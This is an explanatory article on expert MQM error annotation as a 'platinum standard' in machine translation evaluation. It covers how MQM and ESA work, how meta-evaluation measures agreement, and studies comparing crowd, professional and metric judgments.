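# Expert error annotation as the platinum standard for judging cheaper evaluation methods

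## What expert error annotation is and why it was called a platinum standard

Expert error annotation is a method for judging the quality of a text. Trained people, in the best-documented case professional translators, read a text closely and mark each error they find, noting its kind and seriousness. A formula then turns the list of errors into a score. Because the work is slow and expensive, researchers usually pay for it only on a sample of texts, then use the results as the standard for deciding which cheaper methods to trust. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) called such data for machine translation a "platinum standard", from which one could derive various ordinary gold standards.

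### Why translation needs judges

A program cannot check a translation the way it checks a sum, because a sentence has many good translations and nobody can list them all. For example, "It's pouring", "It is raining heavily" and "The rain is coming down in buckets" all translate the German *Es regnet in Strömen*. Someone has to judge, and the judgment is often close, as when comparing a natural sentence that has a small inaccuracy with a stiff one that has none.

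Direct assessment is quick because the annotator only gives each translation a score from 0 to 100, without marking any errors. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), a yearly meeting whose contests produce most of the public data in this field, started in 2006 with five-point ratings of adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and fluency (how well the result reads). From 2008 to 2016 it asked people to rank competing translations, and in 2017 it adopted direct assessment as its official measure. WMT's choice of raters depended on its budget. For Chinese–English in 2020, it used crowd workers, who are hired through online platforms for small paid tasks. They compared the machine's English with a human's English translation and never looked at the Chinese.

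In *A journey of MT research*, a talk on this work, Freitag (2022) compared crowd workers and professionals as judges of translation. Crowd workers are fast, and no single worker can sway the result, but their ratings of individual passages are noisy and they tend to prefer easy, literal translations. Professionals rate individual passages reliably, but they cost more, take longer, and are so few that one person's habits can shift the final figures.

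An automatic metric, a program that scores translations, is cheaper than either. Many metrics compare the output with a reference translation, which a human translator has written from scratch. Others score the translation against the source text alone (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). BLEU, an old and simple metric, counts the short word sequences that the output shares with the reference translation. When Freitag examined these matches for one strong German system, the most frequent, with 28 occurrences, was the German for "he said" with its punctuation. A system that translates literally and uses common words will collect many such matches, whether or not it gets the difficult parts right.

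### How meta-evaluation measures agreement

Researchers therefore need to evaluate the evaluation methods, which they call meta-evaluation. This nearly always means measuring how well a method agrees with human annotation of the same translations. Agreement can mean several things, though, and a method may do well in one sense and poorly in another.

One difference is between the segment level and the system level. A segment is a single passage, from one sentence to a paragraph. A system's score is the average over all its segments. Suppose an expert and a metric both score two translation systems, X and Y, on four passages, with higher numbers for better translations:

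| Passage | Expert, X | Expert, Y | Metric, X | Metric, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 75 | 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 75 |
| 4 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 75 |
| Average | 75 | 70 | 75 | 70 |

The metric's averages are perfect even though it picks the wrong translation on all four passages. A company could therefore use it to decide which system to buy, but not to find the passages that need repair.

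At either level, the simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of item pairs in which the metric and the humans rank the same item higher. If the experts rank four systems A, B, C, D and the metric ranks them A, C, B, D, the metric gets one of the six pairs wrong (B against C), so its pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. The measure is coarse when there are few systems. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 sets of translations, which gives 78 pairs, so each wrong pair lowered accuracy by 1.28 percentage points. At the segment level, the usual pair is two translations of the same source passage. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), for instance, checks how often an automatic evaluator picks the translation that ranks higher in the human annotation.

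Rank correlation puts the same information on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). Kendall's tau subtracts the number of disagreeing pairs from the number of agreeing pairs and divides by the total number of pairs, which in the example gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Spearman's correlation is based on how far each item has moved in the ranking, and gives 0.8 for the same four systems. The two values differ even though the ranking mistake is the same, so a tau from one paper is not comparable with a Spearman correlation from another.

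Older work mostly used Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores themselves fit a straight line. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026), citing a 2020 analysis by Mathur and colleagues, notes that a single very bad system can dominate this correlation. Suppose the experts give four systems −1.0, −1.1, −1.2 and −10, and a metric gives them 80, 81, 82 and 20. The metric reverses the order of the three good systems, so half of the six pairs are wrong and Kendall's tau is zero. Its Pearson correlation is still above 0.99, because both the metric and the experts score the fourth system far below the others.

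Some programs predict the errors themselves, so evaluators also need to compare the passages a program marks with those an expert marks. Character F1 does this by counting characters. Suppose an expert marks a ten-character word as a major error, and a program marks twenty characters including that word, also as major. Half of what the program marked is right (precision 0.5), and it found the whole error (recall 1.0). F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.67. If the program had called the error minor, the overlap would earn half credit and F1 would fall to 0.33. Character F1 gives no credit for near misses. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) points out that a program that wrongly marks one character and a program that wrongly marks a whole clause both get zero if neither touches the real error. For its 2026 contest, WMT (2026) moved to a measure that first pairs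 each predicted error with at most one human-marked error and then gives credit for the share of characters they have in common.

All of these numbers are useful only if the human annotation is good. A metric that agrees closely with careless ratings repeats their mistakes.

### The argument for listing errors

Freitag and colleagues start from the claim that "any scoring or ranking of translations is implicitly based on an identification of ...". A rater who gives a translation 70 out of 100 has presumably noticed errors and taken off 30 points for them. If so, the rater has identified the errors and decided how much each one matters, but direct assessment records only the final score. Freitag and colleagues propose having experts mark the errors and using a formula to weight them.

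Expert error annotation was called a platinum standard because it keeps the list of errors separate from the score, so the same list can produce a gold-standard score for each purpose. A hospital that translates dosage instructions cares about every wrong number and very little about style, while a publisher of novels may have nearly the opposite priorities. If two translations both score 70, neither the hospital nor the publisher can tell which one suits it. With a list of errors, categories and severities, each can compute a score using its own weights, without paying the experts again.

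Freitag's talk adds some practical reasons. A rater who has to point at errors cannot "wing it" on a long and tiring passage. Free translations are also judged more fairly, since a rater who dislikes an unusual phrasing has to say what is wrong with it and may find that nothing is. Freitag concludes that designers of simpler and cheaper schemes can measure their correlation with the platinum data.

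None of this was new, as Freitag and colleagues acknowledge. The idea underlies Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that two European Union research projects developed between 2012 and 2018. MQM lists many types of translation errors, and users choose the ones they need and set their own weights. The 2021 paper contributed a version of MQM for general machine translation and annotations of more than 100,000 segments from WMT's 2020 contest.

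### The MQM procedure, step by step

Freitag and colleagues hired professional translators who were native speakers of the target language, six for English–German and six for Chinese–English. Three of the six rated each segment. The researchers rotated the documents through all 20 possible groups of three, so that no fixed trio judged a large part of the data together. Each annotator rated all ten versions of every document they received, including the human translations, without knowing which was which.

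Annotators saw the whole document and worked through it in order. The guidelines strictly required them to judge each phrase in context. They had to mark a phrase as an error if it was unacceptable in the document, even if it would be fine elsewhere, but not if it only looked doubtful on its own.

The annotator highlights the words affected by each error. Two mistranslated words in a sentence count as two errors, but if several errors fall on the same words, the annotator records only the most severe. The annotator marks at most five errors per segment, choosing the most severe if there are more. This cap keeps long segments from accumulating very large penalties, but it also means that a segment with nine major errors is recorded as having five.

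The main error categories are accuracy (something mistranslated, added, omitted or left untranslated), fluency (problems such as grammar, spelling and punctuation), terminology, style, and locale conventions such as date formats. A special category, non-translation, covers a whole segment so garbled that listing its errors would be pointless, and annotators mark no other errors in that segment. They label mistakes in the source text separately, and these do not count against the translation.

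Annotators mark each error as major, minor or neutral. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader. A minor one would be noticeable or a little unpleasant without changing the meaning. A neutral mark records a personal preference and does not count. Many MQM schemes also have a critical level. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because the harm an error does depends on how the text is used, and they expected annotators to draw the line between critical and major quite subjectively.

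A major error adds 5 points to a segment's penalty and a minor error adds 1. Minor punctuation errors add only 0.1, since they rarely affect meaning and a program can easily fix them. Non-translation adds 25, and neutral marks add nothing. The penalty ranges from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst), and the segment's final score is the average of the annotators' penalties.

The guidelines leave many questions open, such as whether "1 inch" should become *1 Zoll*, 1 cm or 2.54 cm in German. Freitag and colleagues "resisted the temptation" to settle such questions in a long rulebook and relied on the judgment of professionals instead. The expert standard therefore depends partly on unwritten professional custom.

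### Scoring a translation by hand

Take the German sentence *Die Bank schließt heute um 16 Uhr, weil der Direktor krank ist* ("The bank closes at 4 pm today because the manager is ill"), and suppose a machine produces: "The bench closes at 6 pm today because the director has illness ." An annotator might mark it like this:

| Marked words | Category | Severity | Points (major = 5) | Points (major = 10) |
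|---|---|---|---|---|
| bench | Accuracy, mistranslation | Major | 5 | 10 |
| 6 pm | Accuracy, mistranslation | Major | 5 | 10 |
| has illness | Style, awkward | Minor | 1 | 1 |
| space before the full stop | Fluency, punctuation | Minor | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| director | Terminology | Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 11.1 | 21.1 |

If a second annotator overlooks "has illness" and a third grades the wrong hour as a minor error, their totals under the standard weights are 10.1 and 7.1. The segment's score is the average of all three annotators' totals, about 9.4.

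The last column uses the weight for major errors that the MQM standard recommends. The change hardly matters for a single translation, because the penalty grows but the errors stay the same. (The penalty for non-translation would have to rise to 50, or complete gibberish would receive a smaller penalty than three major errors.) But the change can reverse the ranking of two systems with close scores. Suppose system P makes 0.2 major and 1.5 minor errors per segment, and system Q makes 0.3 and 0.9. With a major weight of 5, Q has the lower penalty, 2.4 points to 2.5. With a weight of 10, P has the lower penalty, 3.5 to 3.9. Some real rankings are nearly as sensitive to the weight. In the English–German results of Freitag and colleagues, a system named eTranslation beat Tencent's by 2.33 penalty points to 2.35, and doubling the points from major errors would leave the two level at about 3.52.

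Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors by fixing the minor weight at 1 and trying major weights from 1 to 10. For each, they recomputed the ranking of systems on many random draws from the data, a method called resampling, to see how stable the ranking was. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and distinguishing the systems. The trade-off probably arose because major errors were rare in German, about 12% of all errors marked, so a few of them would determine the ranking under a very heavy weight.

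Stability and separation are reasonable goals, but neither is evidence that readers find a major error five times as bad as a minor one. Kocmi and colleagues later provided some evidence of that kind. They had annotators mark errors and also give each segment an overall score, and found that a weight of 4.8 made the two match best. That is close to 5, but it comes from one language pair, English–German, and reflects the judgments of annotators, not readers. WMT's 2026 rules for turning predicted errors into scores deduct 10 points for a major error and 2.5 for a minor one, a ratio of four to one.

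### ESA, the simplified descendant

MQM is expensive. In the study by Kocmi and colleagues, the MQM experts earned twice the hourly wage of the other annotators, and trained MQM annotators are hard to find for many smaller languages. Kocmi and colleagues designed Error Span Annotation (ESA) to keep most of MQM's benefit for less money. The annotator marks each error as minor or major, but not its type. A [MISSING] tag after the text stands for anything the translation left out. With the marked errors still visible, the annotator then scores the segment from 0 to 100. The guidelines describe four points on the scale: at 0 no meaning is preserved, at 33 some is, at 66 most is, and at 100 meaning and grammar are perfect.

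Marking errors first prepares the annotator to give a score. Someone who has just highlighted two major errors is unlikely to hastily give a 90. The typical annotator needed 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM, and the work required only translators or bilingual speakers.

Kocmi and colleagues also criticized the MQM formula for ignoring length. If a passage with two major errors loses 10 points, the same passage printed twice loses 20, although the translation is no worse. The formula can also penalize one mistake twice. In one of their examples, a German system chose the wrong verb for "enter", which also made the auxiliary verb wrong, and the annotator marked both places. A person giving an overall score can see that this is a single mistake, and the same annotator gave the sentence 70%.

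But ESA gives up part of what made the error list "platinum". Without categories, the only way to compute different scores for the hospital and the novelist is to change the balance between major and minor errors. Annotators also have to weigh the errors themselves when they give the final score, which Freitag and colleagues wanted to spare them. Kocmi and colleagues accept the loss of detail because they aim to evaluate systems, not diagnose them, and others can sort the marked errors into categories later.

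In 2025, WMT used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for only two. For 2026, it used a newer variant, contrastive ESA, for its "gold standard" in all 21 language pairs (WMT, 2026). In this variant, the annotator sees several translations of the same document side by side. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this setup with professional English-to-Japanese translators and found that the average time per segment fell from 78 seconds with one translation on the screen to 54 with three. The 2026 annotation would be hard to do at the same scale with full MQM. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems, all with an empty category field.

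### What the word "platinum" assumes

Judging other evaluation methods against expert error annotations assumes that a list of errors captures what we want to know about quality. This assumption of validity is open to question. MQM only subtracts points for errors, so a dull but correct translation and a brilliant one both score 0. There is also some evidence against the premise that every score rests on noticed errors. When Kocmi and colleagues compared ESA with WMT's MQM data, the ESA annotators' overall scores agreed with the MQM data better than scores computed from the errors those annotators had marked. Either the annotators knew something about the translations that they had not marked, or the formula combined their marks badly.

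The validity of expert annotation is hard to test because there is no higher standard to check it against. One of Freitag's slides reads, "There is no ground truth!" He instead uses anchor points, which are comparisons whose answer one is confident of beforehand. Human translations should score at least as well as machine translations, and systems adapted to news should do at least as well on news as general ones. MQM passed this test for English–German in 2020, whereas WMT's own ratings had ranked one of three human translations last of ten. But an anchor point works only while everyone is sure of the answer. In the English–Japanese test by Zouhar and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the professional human translation in all four versions of the experiment. The machine may have been better, or the annotation may have missed something, and this anchor point no longer helps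 to decide which.

Reliability is the assumption that another team of experts, or the same team a month later, would mark much the same errors. Averaging over three annotators reduces the effect of individual slips, but not of differences between whole teams in what they mark. When Kocmi and colleagues repeated MQM on a sample of WMT's translations with other professionals, the new team marked about a seventh as many errors.

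The remaining assumption is that the standard and the methods it judges are independent, with neither used to make the other. To keep human ratings independent, Freitag and colleagues used separate groups of professionals for MQM and for a simpler rating scheme they wanted to compare with it. Independence is harder to arrange for automatic metrics, because expert annotations are also the best material for training them. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes a Google error-marking model that was trained on WMT's MQM data from 2020 to 2023 and tested during development on the MQM data from 2024. The test translations were new to the model, but they were annotated under the same scheme as its training data. Close agreement with the 2024 annotators could therefore mean that the model is good at finding errors, or that it is good at predicting what people who follow this scheme will mark.

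## Experiments that score the same translations in several ways

Researchers can test a cheap evaluation method by scoring the same translations with it and with an expensive one, then comparing the results. Freitag and colleagues did this with four evaluations in a 2021 study, and the result became the main argument for preferring the expert standard to crowd ratings. Later researchers used the same design to test possible replacements for MQM.

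### The 2021 comparison

Freitag and colleagues used news translations from WMT's 2020 contest, covering 1,418 English–German segments from 130 documents and 2,000 Chinese–English segments from 155 documents. They chose ten outputs for each language pair: seven machine systems and three human translations for English–German, and eight machine systems and two human translations for Chinese–English.

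Linguists produced Human-P, one of the German human translations, by rewording an existing translation as heavily as they could, with synonyms and different sentence structures. A rater who expects a literal translation will find Human-P odd even where it is correct.

The evaluations differed in several ways:

| Evaluation | Raters | Task | Ratings per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT, English–German | 115 researchers and translators | Score from 0 to 100, judged against the source | 0.47 |
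| WMT, Chinese–English | 219 crowd workers | Score from 0 to 100, judged against a reference translation | 0.86 |
| Crowd scale | 276 crowd workers for German, 70 for Chinese | Score from 0 to 6, judged against the source | 3 for German, 1 for Chinese |
| Professional scale | 6 professional translators per language pair | Score from 0 to 6, judged against the source | 3 |
| MQM | 6 other professional translators per language pair | Marking errors, judged against the source | 3 |

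On the seven-point scale, 6 stood for perfect meaning and grammar, 4 for most of the meaning preserved, 2 for some of it preserved, and 0 for nonsense. The professionals' ratings on this scale cost about as much as the crowd's, and MQM cost three times as much as either.

### How the rankings changed

WMT's raters ranked Human-P last of the ten German outputs, but the MQM experts ranked it third, behind the other two human translations. In Chinese–English, WMT scored only one of the two human translations and ranked it ninth of nine, whereas the MQM experts ranked it second of ten. Some machine systems fell under MQM. DiDi's Chinese–English system dropped from second to ninth, and the German system Online-B dropped from fifth to ninth.

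The published rankings also show how many pairs of outputs each evaluation put in the same order as MQM:

| Evaluation | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| WMT | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowd scale | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Professional scale | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |

For Chinese–English, WMT's raters agreed with the experts exactly as often as expected by chance. Their scores hardly separated the eight machine systems, which all averaged between 76.5 and 78.0 out of 100. The order depended on how WMT averaged the scores. DeepMind's system came first on the raw scores but sixth after WMT adjusted for how strict each rater was.

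More surprisingly, crowd workers who gave a quick score from 0 to 6 for German came much closer to the experts than WMT's researchers and translators did.

### What happened to the metrics

On average, automatic metrics also agreed more closely with MQM than with the WMT scores. Freitag and colleagues took the metrics entered in WMT's 2020 contest and compared their scores for the machine systems with both sets of human scores. Replacing the WMT scores with MQM raised the average system-level Kendall correlation from 0.436 to 0.637 for English–German and from 0.309 to 0.443 for Chinese–English. Most metrics agreed with MQM better than the WMT raters did. The segment-level averages also rose, but only to 0.228 and 0.298, respectively.

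These system-level averages are uncertain because there were only seven or eight systems to rank. The average p-value for the correlation with MQM was 0.10 for German and 0.23 for Chinese, where the p-value is the probability of a correlation this strong arising by chance.

The improvement also depended on leaving out the human translations. When Freitag and colleagues added them to the outputs the metrics scored, the average correlation with MQM fell to 0.123 for English–German and 0.159 for Chinese–English, while the correlation with the WMT scores stayed at 0.387 and 0.426. On human translations, therefore, the metrics agreed more with WMT's raters than with the experts.

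Seven German systems form 21 pairs, and adding two human translations brings the number to 36. With those additions, the metrics' average agreement with the experts fell from 0.637 to 0.123. If both averages cover the same metrics, the metrics ordered about four in five of the 15 new pairs differently from the experts. For Chinese–English, where one human translation joined eight systems, it was about nine in ten. A metric that was useful for choosing between the machine systems of 2020 could therefore be almost always wrong about whether a human translation was better than a machine one.

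### Which difference between the evaluations mattered?

Comparing WMT with MQM cannot establish why the rankings changed, because the evaluations differed in rater expertise, task, number of ratings and, for Chinese, whether raters saw the source text. The role of context also differed, though less than the study's title suggests. All the raters could see the surrounding document, but the MQM guidelines emphasized it most.

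The number of ratings probably matters more than the debate about crowd workers would suggest. In the preprint of their study, Freitag and colleagues drew smaller samples from the MQM data to see how many ratings would reproduce the full ranking. They needed 951 ratings per system for German and 3,720 for Chinese to reach an expected Kendall correlation of 0.9, while WMT had about 670 and 1,720. Even MQM experts would have fallen short with so few ratings. WMT also rated different documents for different systems, so one system could have received easier texts than another.

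Comparing the crowd with the professionals on the seven-point scale can isolate the effect of expertise. In German, where both groups gave three ratings per segment, the professionals agreed with MQM on three more pairs than the crowd did. The groups differed more in how clearly they separated the outputs. The crowd's averages for all ten lay between 4.85 and 5.31, while the professionals' ran from 3.32 to 5.16. The crowd also ranked Human-P fifth, below two machine systems, while the professionals ranked it third. In Chinese, the crowd did much worse than the professionals, but it gave only one rating per segment, so expertise does not fully explain the gap.

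A lack of expertise also doesn't easily explain WMT's German results. In their abstract, Freitag and colleagues refer to a ranking "established by the WMT crowd workers", but they report that only the Chinese–English raters were crowd workers. The German raters were researchers and translators, and they agreed with MQM less than real crowd workers did. Few ratings and uneven coverage seem more likely causes.

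Comparing the professional scale with MQM isolates the effect of the protocol, since both groups of raters were professionals, saw the source text and gave three ratings per segment. The protocol made almost no difference at the system level, where the two rankings differed by one swap in German and one tie in Chinese.

This agreement is not fully independent, because Freitag and colleagues chose the MQM error weights partly because they matched the professionals' ranking. The choice cannot have mattered much, though, since ranking the outputs by major errors alone swaps only one neighbouring pair in each language.

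For individual segments, however, the Kendall correlation between the professional scale and MQM was only about 0.5. Leaving ties aside, this means the two groups put roughly one pair in four in opposite orders. Some of this disagreement must be noise, since the professionals who used the scale often disagreed among themselves. Averaging over a thousand segments removes such noise, but that doesn't help someone who wants to know which of two translations of a paragraph is better.

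*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) found the same agreement on averages. Professional annotators assessed more than a million words of literary translation in seven language directions, giving both MQM annotations and an overall score from 0 to 100. The translations came from four language models, each using four ways of producing or revising a draft. The same revision strategy scored best on both measures. But the same people gave both judgments, and someone who has just marked many errors in a text will not usually give it a high score.

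So a buyer who only wants to rank systems gains more from hiring professionals than from having them list errors. Freitag and colleagues judged scale ratings by professionals sufficient for a campaign like WMT's, but recommended MQM for closer comparisons, such as between two versions of one system.

### Keeping the annotators the same

Even the cleanest comparison in the 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues used separate groups of professionals, so any difference between the protocols could also be a difference between the twelve individuals. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) instead had the same three professionals judge each translation three times, using ordinary MQM, MQM with two translations side by side, and a simple choice of the better translation with no errors marked. The translations came from WMT's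 2023 contest, and the researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality.

They measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Each annotator's judgment counted as a preference for one translation, for the other, or for neither:

| Protocol | Chinese–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MQM | 0.218 | 0.235 |
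| Side-by-side MQM | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Side-by-side choice | 0.238 | 0.240 |

All six agreement values are low, perhaps partly because the systems were so close. The professionals agreed least on which translation was better when they used ordinary MQM, in both languages, so listing errors was not enough to make them agree. Agreement was slightly higher with a task that requires no error marking, which Song and colleagues estimate to be a third cheaper.

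Song and colleagues also found a likely reason. Annotators using ordinary MQM often marked an error in one translation but missed the same error in another. They marked such shared errors consistently only 27% of the time in Chinese–English and 45% in English–German. When they saw the translations side by side, the figures rose to 68% and 79%. All three protocols gave stable system rankings, and inconsistent marking mostly averages out over a whole test set, but it can change which of two individual translations scores higher.

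### Is MQM nearer the truth?

The experts' disagreement with WMT's raters shows that at least one group was wrong, but not which. To decide, Freitag and colleagues rely mainly on the expectation that human translations will score higher than machine output. Under MQM, all the human translations ranked above the machine output by a statistically significant margin.

This is a reasonable argument for 2020, but it supports hiring professionals rather than choosing MQM over the simple scale, because the professionals who used the scale also put every human translation first.

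Freitag and colleagues reply that the gap between humans and machines is more visible under MQM. But the two scales have different units, so one has to compare each gap with the distance between the best and worst outputs on the same scale. In Chinese–English, the lower-ranked human translation and the best machine output were 1.41 error points apart under MQM and 0.26 points apart on the other scale, which is 58% of that distance in both cases. The German gap was somewhat larger under MQM, at 27% compared with 20%.

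The argument is also partly circular. Freitag and colleagues treat the high ranking of human translations as a sign that the evaluation worked, then cite the same ranking as evidence that machines had not reached human quality. The ranking can support the second claim only if one already trusts the evaluation. They cite earlier studies in which professionals could tell human from machine translations, but those studies also relied on professionals' judgment. All of these results would look the same if translators as a group overvalued the habits of their own trade.

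Above all, the premise that human translations are better than machine translations is less safe than it was. According to Kocmi and colleagues, WMT's 2023 scores put the human translation first in only two of eight language pairs. Those scores came from direct assessment, but MQM can also rank a human translation below machine output. In the Chinese–English comparison in *Beyond Human-Only* (2024), which used MQM, the original human reference translation came last of eleven, with 5.63 error points per segment, while the best system from WMT had 2.22. Another human translation had 2.05, so whether humans beat the machine depended on which human translation was used.

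In a preliminary comparison for *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024), experts could not agree on whether the human or the machine translations were better. For news, researchers can no longer use the assumption that human translations are better to distinguish good evaluations from bad ones. The assumption may hold for longer in literature, where readers still prefer human work, according to *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026).

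Freitag and colleagues also found that pairs of MQM annotators agreed with each other more than pairs of professionals using the scale did, by 0.584 to 0.304 in German and 0.412 to 0.169 in Chinese. To compare the two, they sorted the MQM penalties into seven bins, such as "more than 0 and up to 5". The average German machine translation had a penalty of about 2.4, so two annotators could mark quite different errors and still give penalties in the same bin. Kocmi and colleagues object to binning because the result depends on the choice of boundaries and favours protocols whose scores are already coarse. Agreement also doesn't show that the experts are right, since they can make the same mistakes.

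Automatic metrics might serve as an independent check because they are not human raters, and they agreed more closely with MQM. For older metrics such as BLEU, however, switching to MQM raised the average correlation from 0.467 to 0.676 in German but lowered it from 0.514 to 0.343 in Chinese. Anyone who accepts the metrics as evidence about machine systems also needs a reason to reject them as evidence about human translations.

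The error lists seem to be better evidence, because a sceptic can look at what the experts marked. In German, the machines lost 4.3 times as many points for mistranslations as the two ordinary human translations did, and 28 times as many for segments too garbled to annotate. But human translators lost more points than machines for adding material not in the source, which Freitag and colleagues think they may do to make a text read well. The annotators did not know which translations were human, but if they had merely been rewarding a familiar style, the humans would probably not have done worse in just this category. This pattern makes it likely that the annotators were finding real errors, although it cannot show that they found all of them or weighed them as a reader would.

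### Testing ESA against MQM

Once researchers accept MQM as the standard, they can use the same design to test cheaper methods. Kocmi and colleagues did this with ESA, in which annotators mark errors without categorizing them and then give a score. They used 207 segments from each of 12 machine systems and one human translation in WMT's 2023 English–German contest. WMT had already collected MQM annotations and direct assessments for these texts. Kocmi and colleagues added two rounds of ESA, one by eight bilingual speakers and one by ten translators, and a new round of MQM by ten professionals experienced in it.

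They treated WMT's MQM data as the gold standard. The first version of their paper gives the system-level agreement of each method with it (Kocmi and colleagues used the bilingual speakers' ESA here):

| Method | Pairs of systems in the same order | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ESA, overall scores | 74 of 78 | 0.973 |
| New round of MQM | 74 of 78 | 0.967 |
| ESA, marked errors only | 70 of 78 | 0.934 |
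| Direct assessment | 69 of 78 | 0.890 |

ESA did as well as the new round of MQM, even though the annotators' training favoured MQM and the standard, which followed the same protocol, should have favoured it too. However, ESA's advantage over direct assessment comes to only five pairs of systems in a single language pair.

No method agreed closely with the standard on individual segments. The Kendall correlation with WMT's MQM was 0.227 and 0.250 for the two rounds of ESA, 0.209 for direct assessment and 0.189 for the new round of MQM. A second team of MQM professionals reproduced the first team's segment scores no better than the direct assessment annotators, who marked no errors. This makes ESA's success harder to interpret, because ESA tied with a round of MQM whose annotators had marked very few errors.

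Kocmi and colleagues also ran two tests that do not rely on WMT's MQM. In one, they measured how many segments a protocol needs before its ranking of systems settles. ESA needed the fewest among the protocols they could fairly compare. This is a useful measure of efficiency, but it assumes, as they state, that the protocols are noisy but unbiased. A biased protocol, such as one that always gave long translations higher scores, would also settle quickly.

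For the other test, they replaced a few words in some translations with random ones and showed annotators both versions. ESA annotators scored the undamaged version higher 86% of the time, compared with 78% for MQM annotators. But MQM annotators marked the damaged words more often, in 76% of cases compared with 56% for ESA. Some ESA annotators evidently noticed a problem and lowered the score without highlighting anything. The missing highlights are a serious fault for anyone who needs to locate the errors, though they do no harm if the goal is only to rank translations.

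Kocmi and colleagues also had annotators repeat their work after two months. They report that ESA annotators were more consistent with themselves than MQM annotators, and the Pearson correlation supports this (0.403 for ESA and 0.189 for MQM). But in the final version of the paper, the Kendall correlation is higher for MQM (0.207) than for ESA (0.149).

The savings are clearer. MQM was almost three times as expensive as ESA, since its annotators were paid at twice the rate and took 49 seconds per segment instead of 34. The timing is approximate, because annotators took breaks of up to several hours mid-task. Pooling all the segments instead of averaging over annotators lowers the estimated time saved from 32% to 23%.

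### Giving the error list to a crowd

The 2021 study tested crowd workers using a simple scale and professionals using both a simple scale and MQM. It did not test crowd workers using MQM, so it left open whether having to mark errors could make up for a lack of training. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2022) tried that combination in *IndicMT Eval*, while collecting data on translation from English into Tamil, Gujarati, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam.

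They began with crowd workers who were native speakers of these languages. In one pilot the workers gave overall scores, which were highly subjective. The workers also ignored some errors when they could see a reference translation, because the reference was imperfect. WMT's 2020 Chinese–English raters also worked from a reference translation and may have ignored errors for the same reason.

In another pilot, the crowd workers used MQM, and their annotations were inconsistent. To fix this, Sai and colleagues gave three workers the same segments and had them discuss their disagreements, hoping that they would converge on a common way of marking. They also had a fourth person combine three workers' annotations. Neither method produced acceptable agreement.

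Sai and colleagues then hired bilingual language experts with translation experience and let them practise on 50 sentences. For each language they compared two experts' scores on 200 segments, and the Kendall correlations ranged from 0.52 for Marathi to 0.61 for Malayalam. The final dataset contains 7,000 annotated segments, 1,400 for each language.

Giving untrained raters an error list does not seem to make them as good as experts. The evidence is thin, because Sai and colleagues give no agreement figures for the failed pilots, and the experts differed from the crowd in more than skill. For instance, they received a monthly salary and may have taken more care. Kocmi and colleagues' bilingual speakers also did well without MQM training, though on the simpler task of ESA. Some knowledge of both languages and a reason to be careful may be enough for marking errors, and professional training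 may be needed mainly for sorting them into categories.

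## Studies that repeat the expert annotation

An expert standard is more useful if other experts would have produced roughly the same one. Researchers check this by repeating the annotation with the same professionals, with different ones, or with people who have more time. Agreement is lower than the word "platinum" suggests, and the reasons for the disagreement matter more than the agreement figures.

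### How far individual experts differ

Freitag and colleagues describe the average penalties that the professional annotators gave in their 2021 data as lying within 20% of the mean for English–German and within 30% for Chinese–English, although the strictest English–German annotator was 23% above the mean. In Chinese–English, the most lenient annotator deducted 3.50 points per segment and the strictest 6.27, while the averages for the eight machine systems ranged only from 5.03 to 5.85. If the most lenient annotator had judged only the worst system and the strictest only the best, the worst system would have looked much better, with a penalty of about 4.2 points against 6.3.

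Each annotator judged all ten outputs of every document they received, so a strict annotator was strict with every system. But annotators also differed in the kinds of error they minded, and having each annotator judge every system does not fully remove the effect of this difference. One Chinese–English annotator deducted nearly twice the average for fluency and slightly less than the average for accuracy. Such an annotator will favour accurate but clumsy systems less than their colleagues do, however fairly the organizers share out the documents.

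Freitag and colleagues used a simulation to arrive at 951 and 3,720 ratings per system as the minimums for a stable ranking. They fitted a statistical model to their annotations and used it to generate hypothetical annotation projects, with three consecutive sentences per document and one rating per sentence. Under this design, 3,720 ratings would require 1,240 documents, eight times as many as the Chinese–English test set contained.

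The simulation treats the full data as the truth, so it estimates how large a sample must be to resemble the full data from the same six people. A different team might produce a different ranking.

### Agreement beyond chance

If most translations are good, two annotators will often agree that a segment has no errors even if neither reads it carefully. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the average disagreement between annotators on the same item and D<sub>e</sub> is the average disagreement between any two scores in the data, whichever items they belong to. For numerical scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference. Alpha falls below zero when annotators systematically disagree.

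Suppose two annotators give penalties to four segments, once for translations of mixed quality and once for translations that are all good:

| Translations | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | D<sub>o</sub> | D<sub>e</sub> | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed quality | 0, 1, 5, 6 | 1, 0, 6, 5 | 1.00 | 14.86 | 0.93 |
| All good | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The annotators disagree less about the good translations, yet alpha drops sharply because those translations differ so little in quality. As machine translation improves, alpha will tend to fall even if annotators work as carefully as before.

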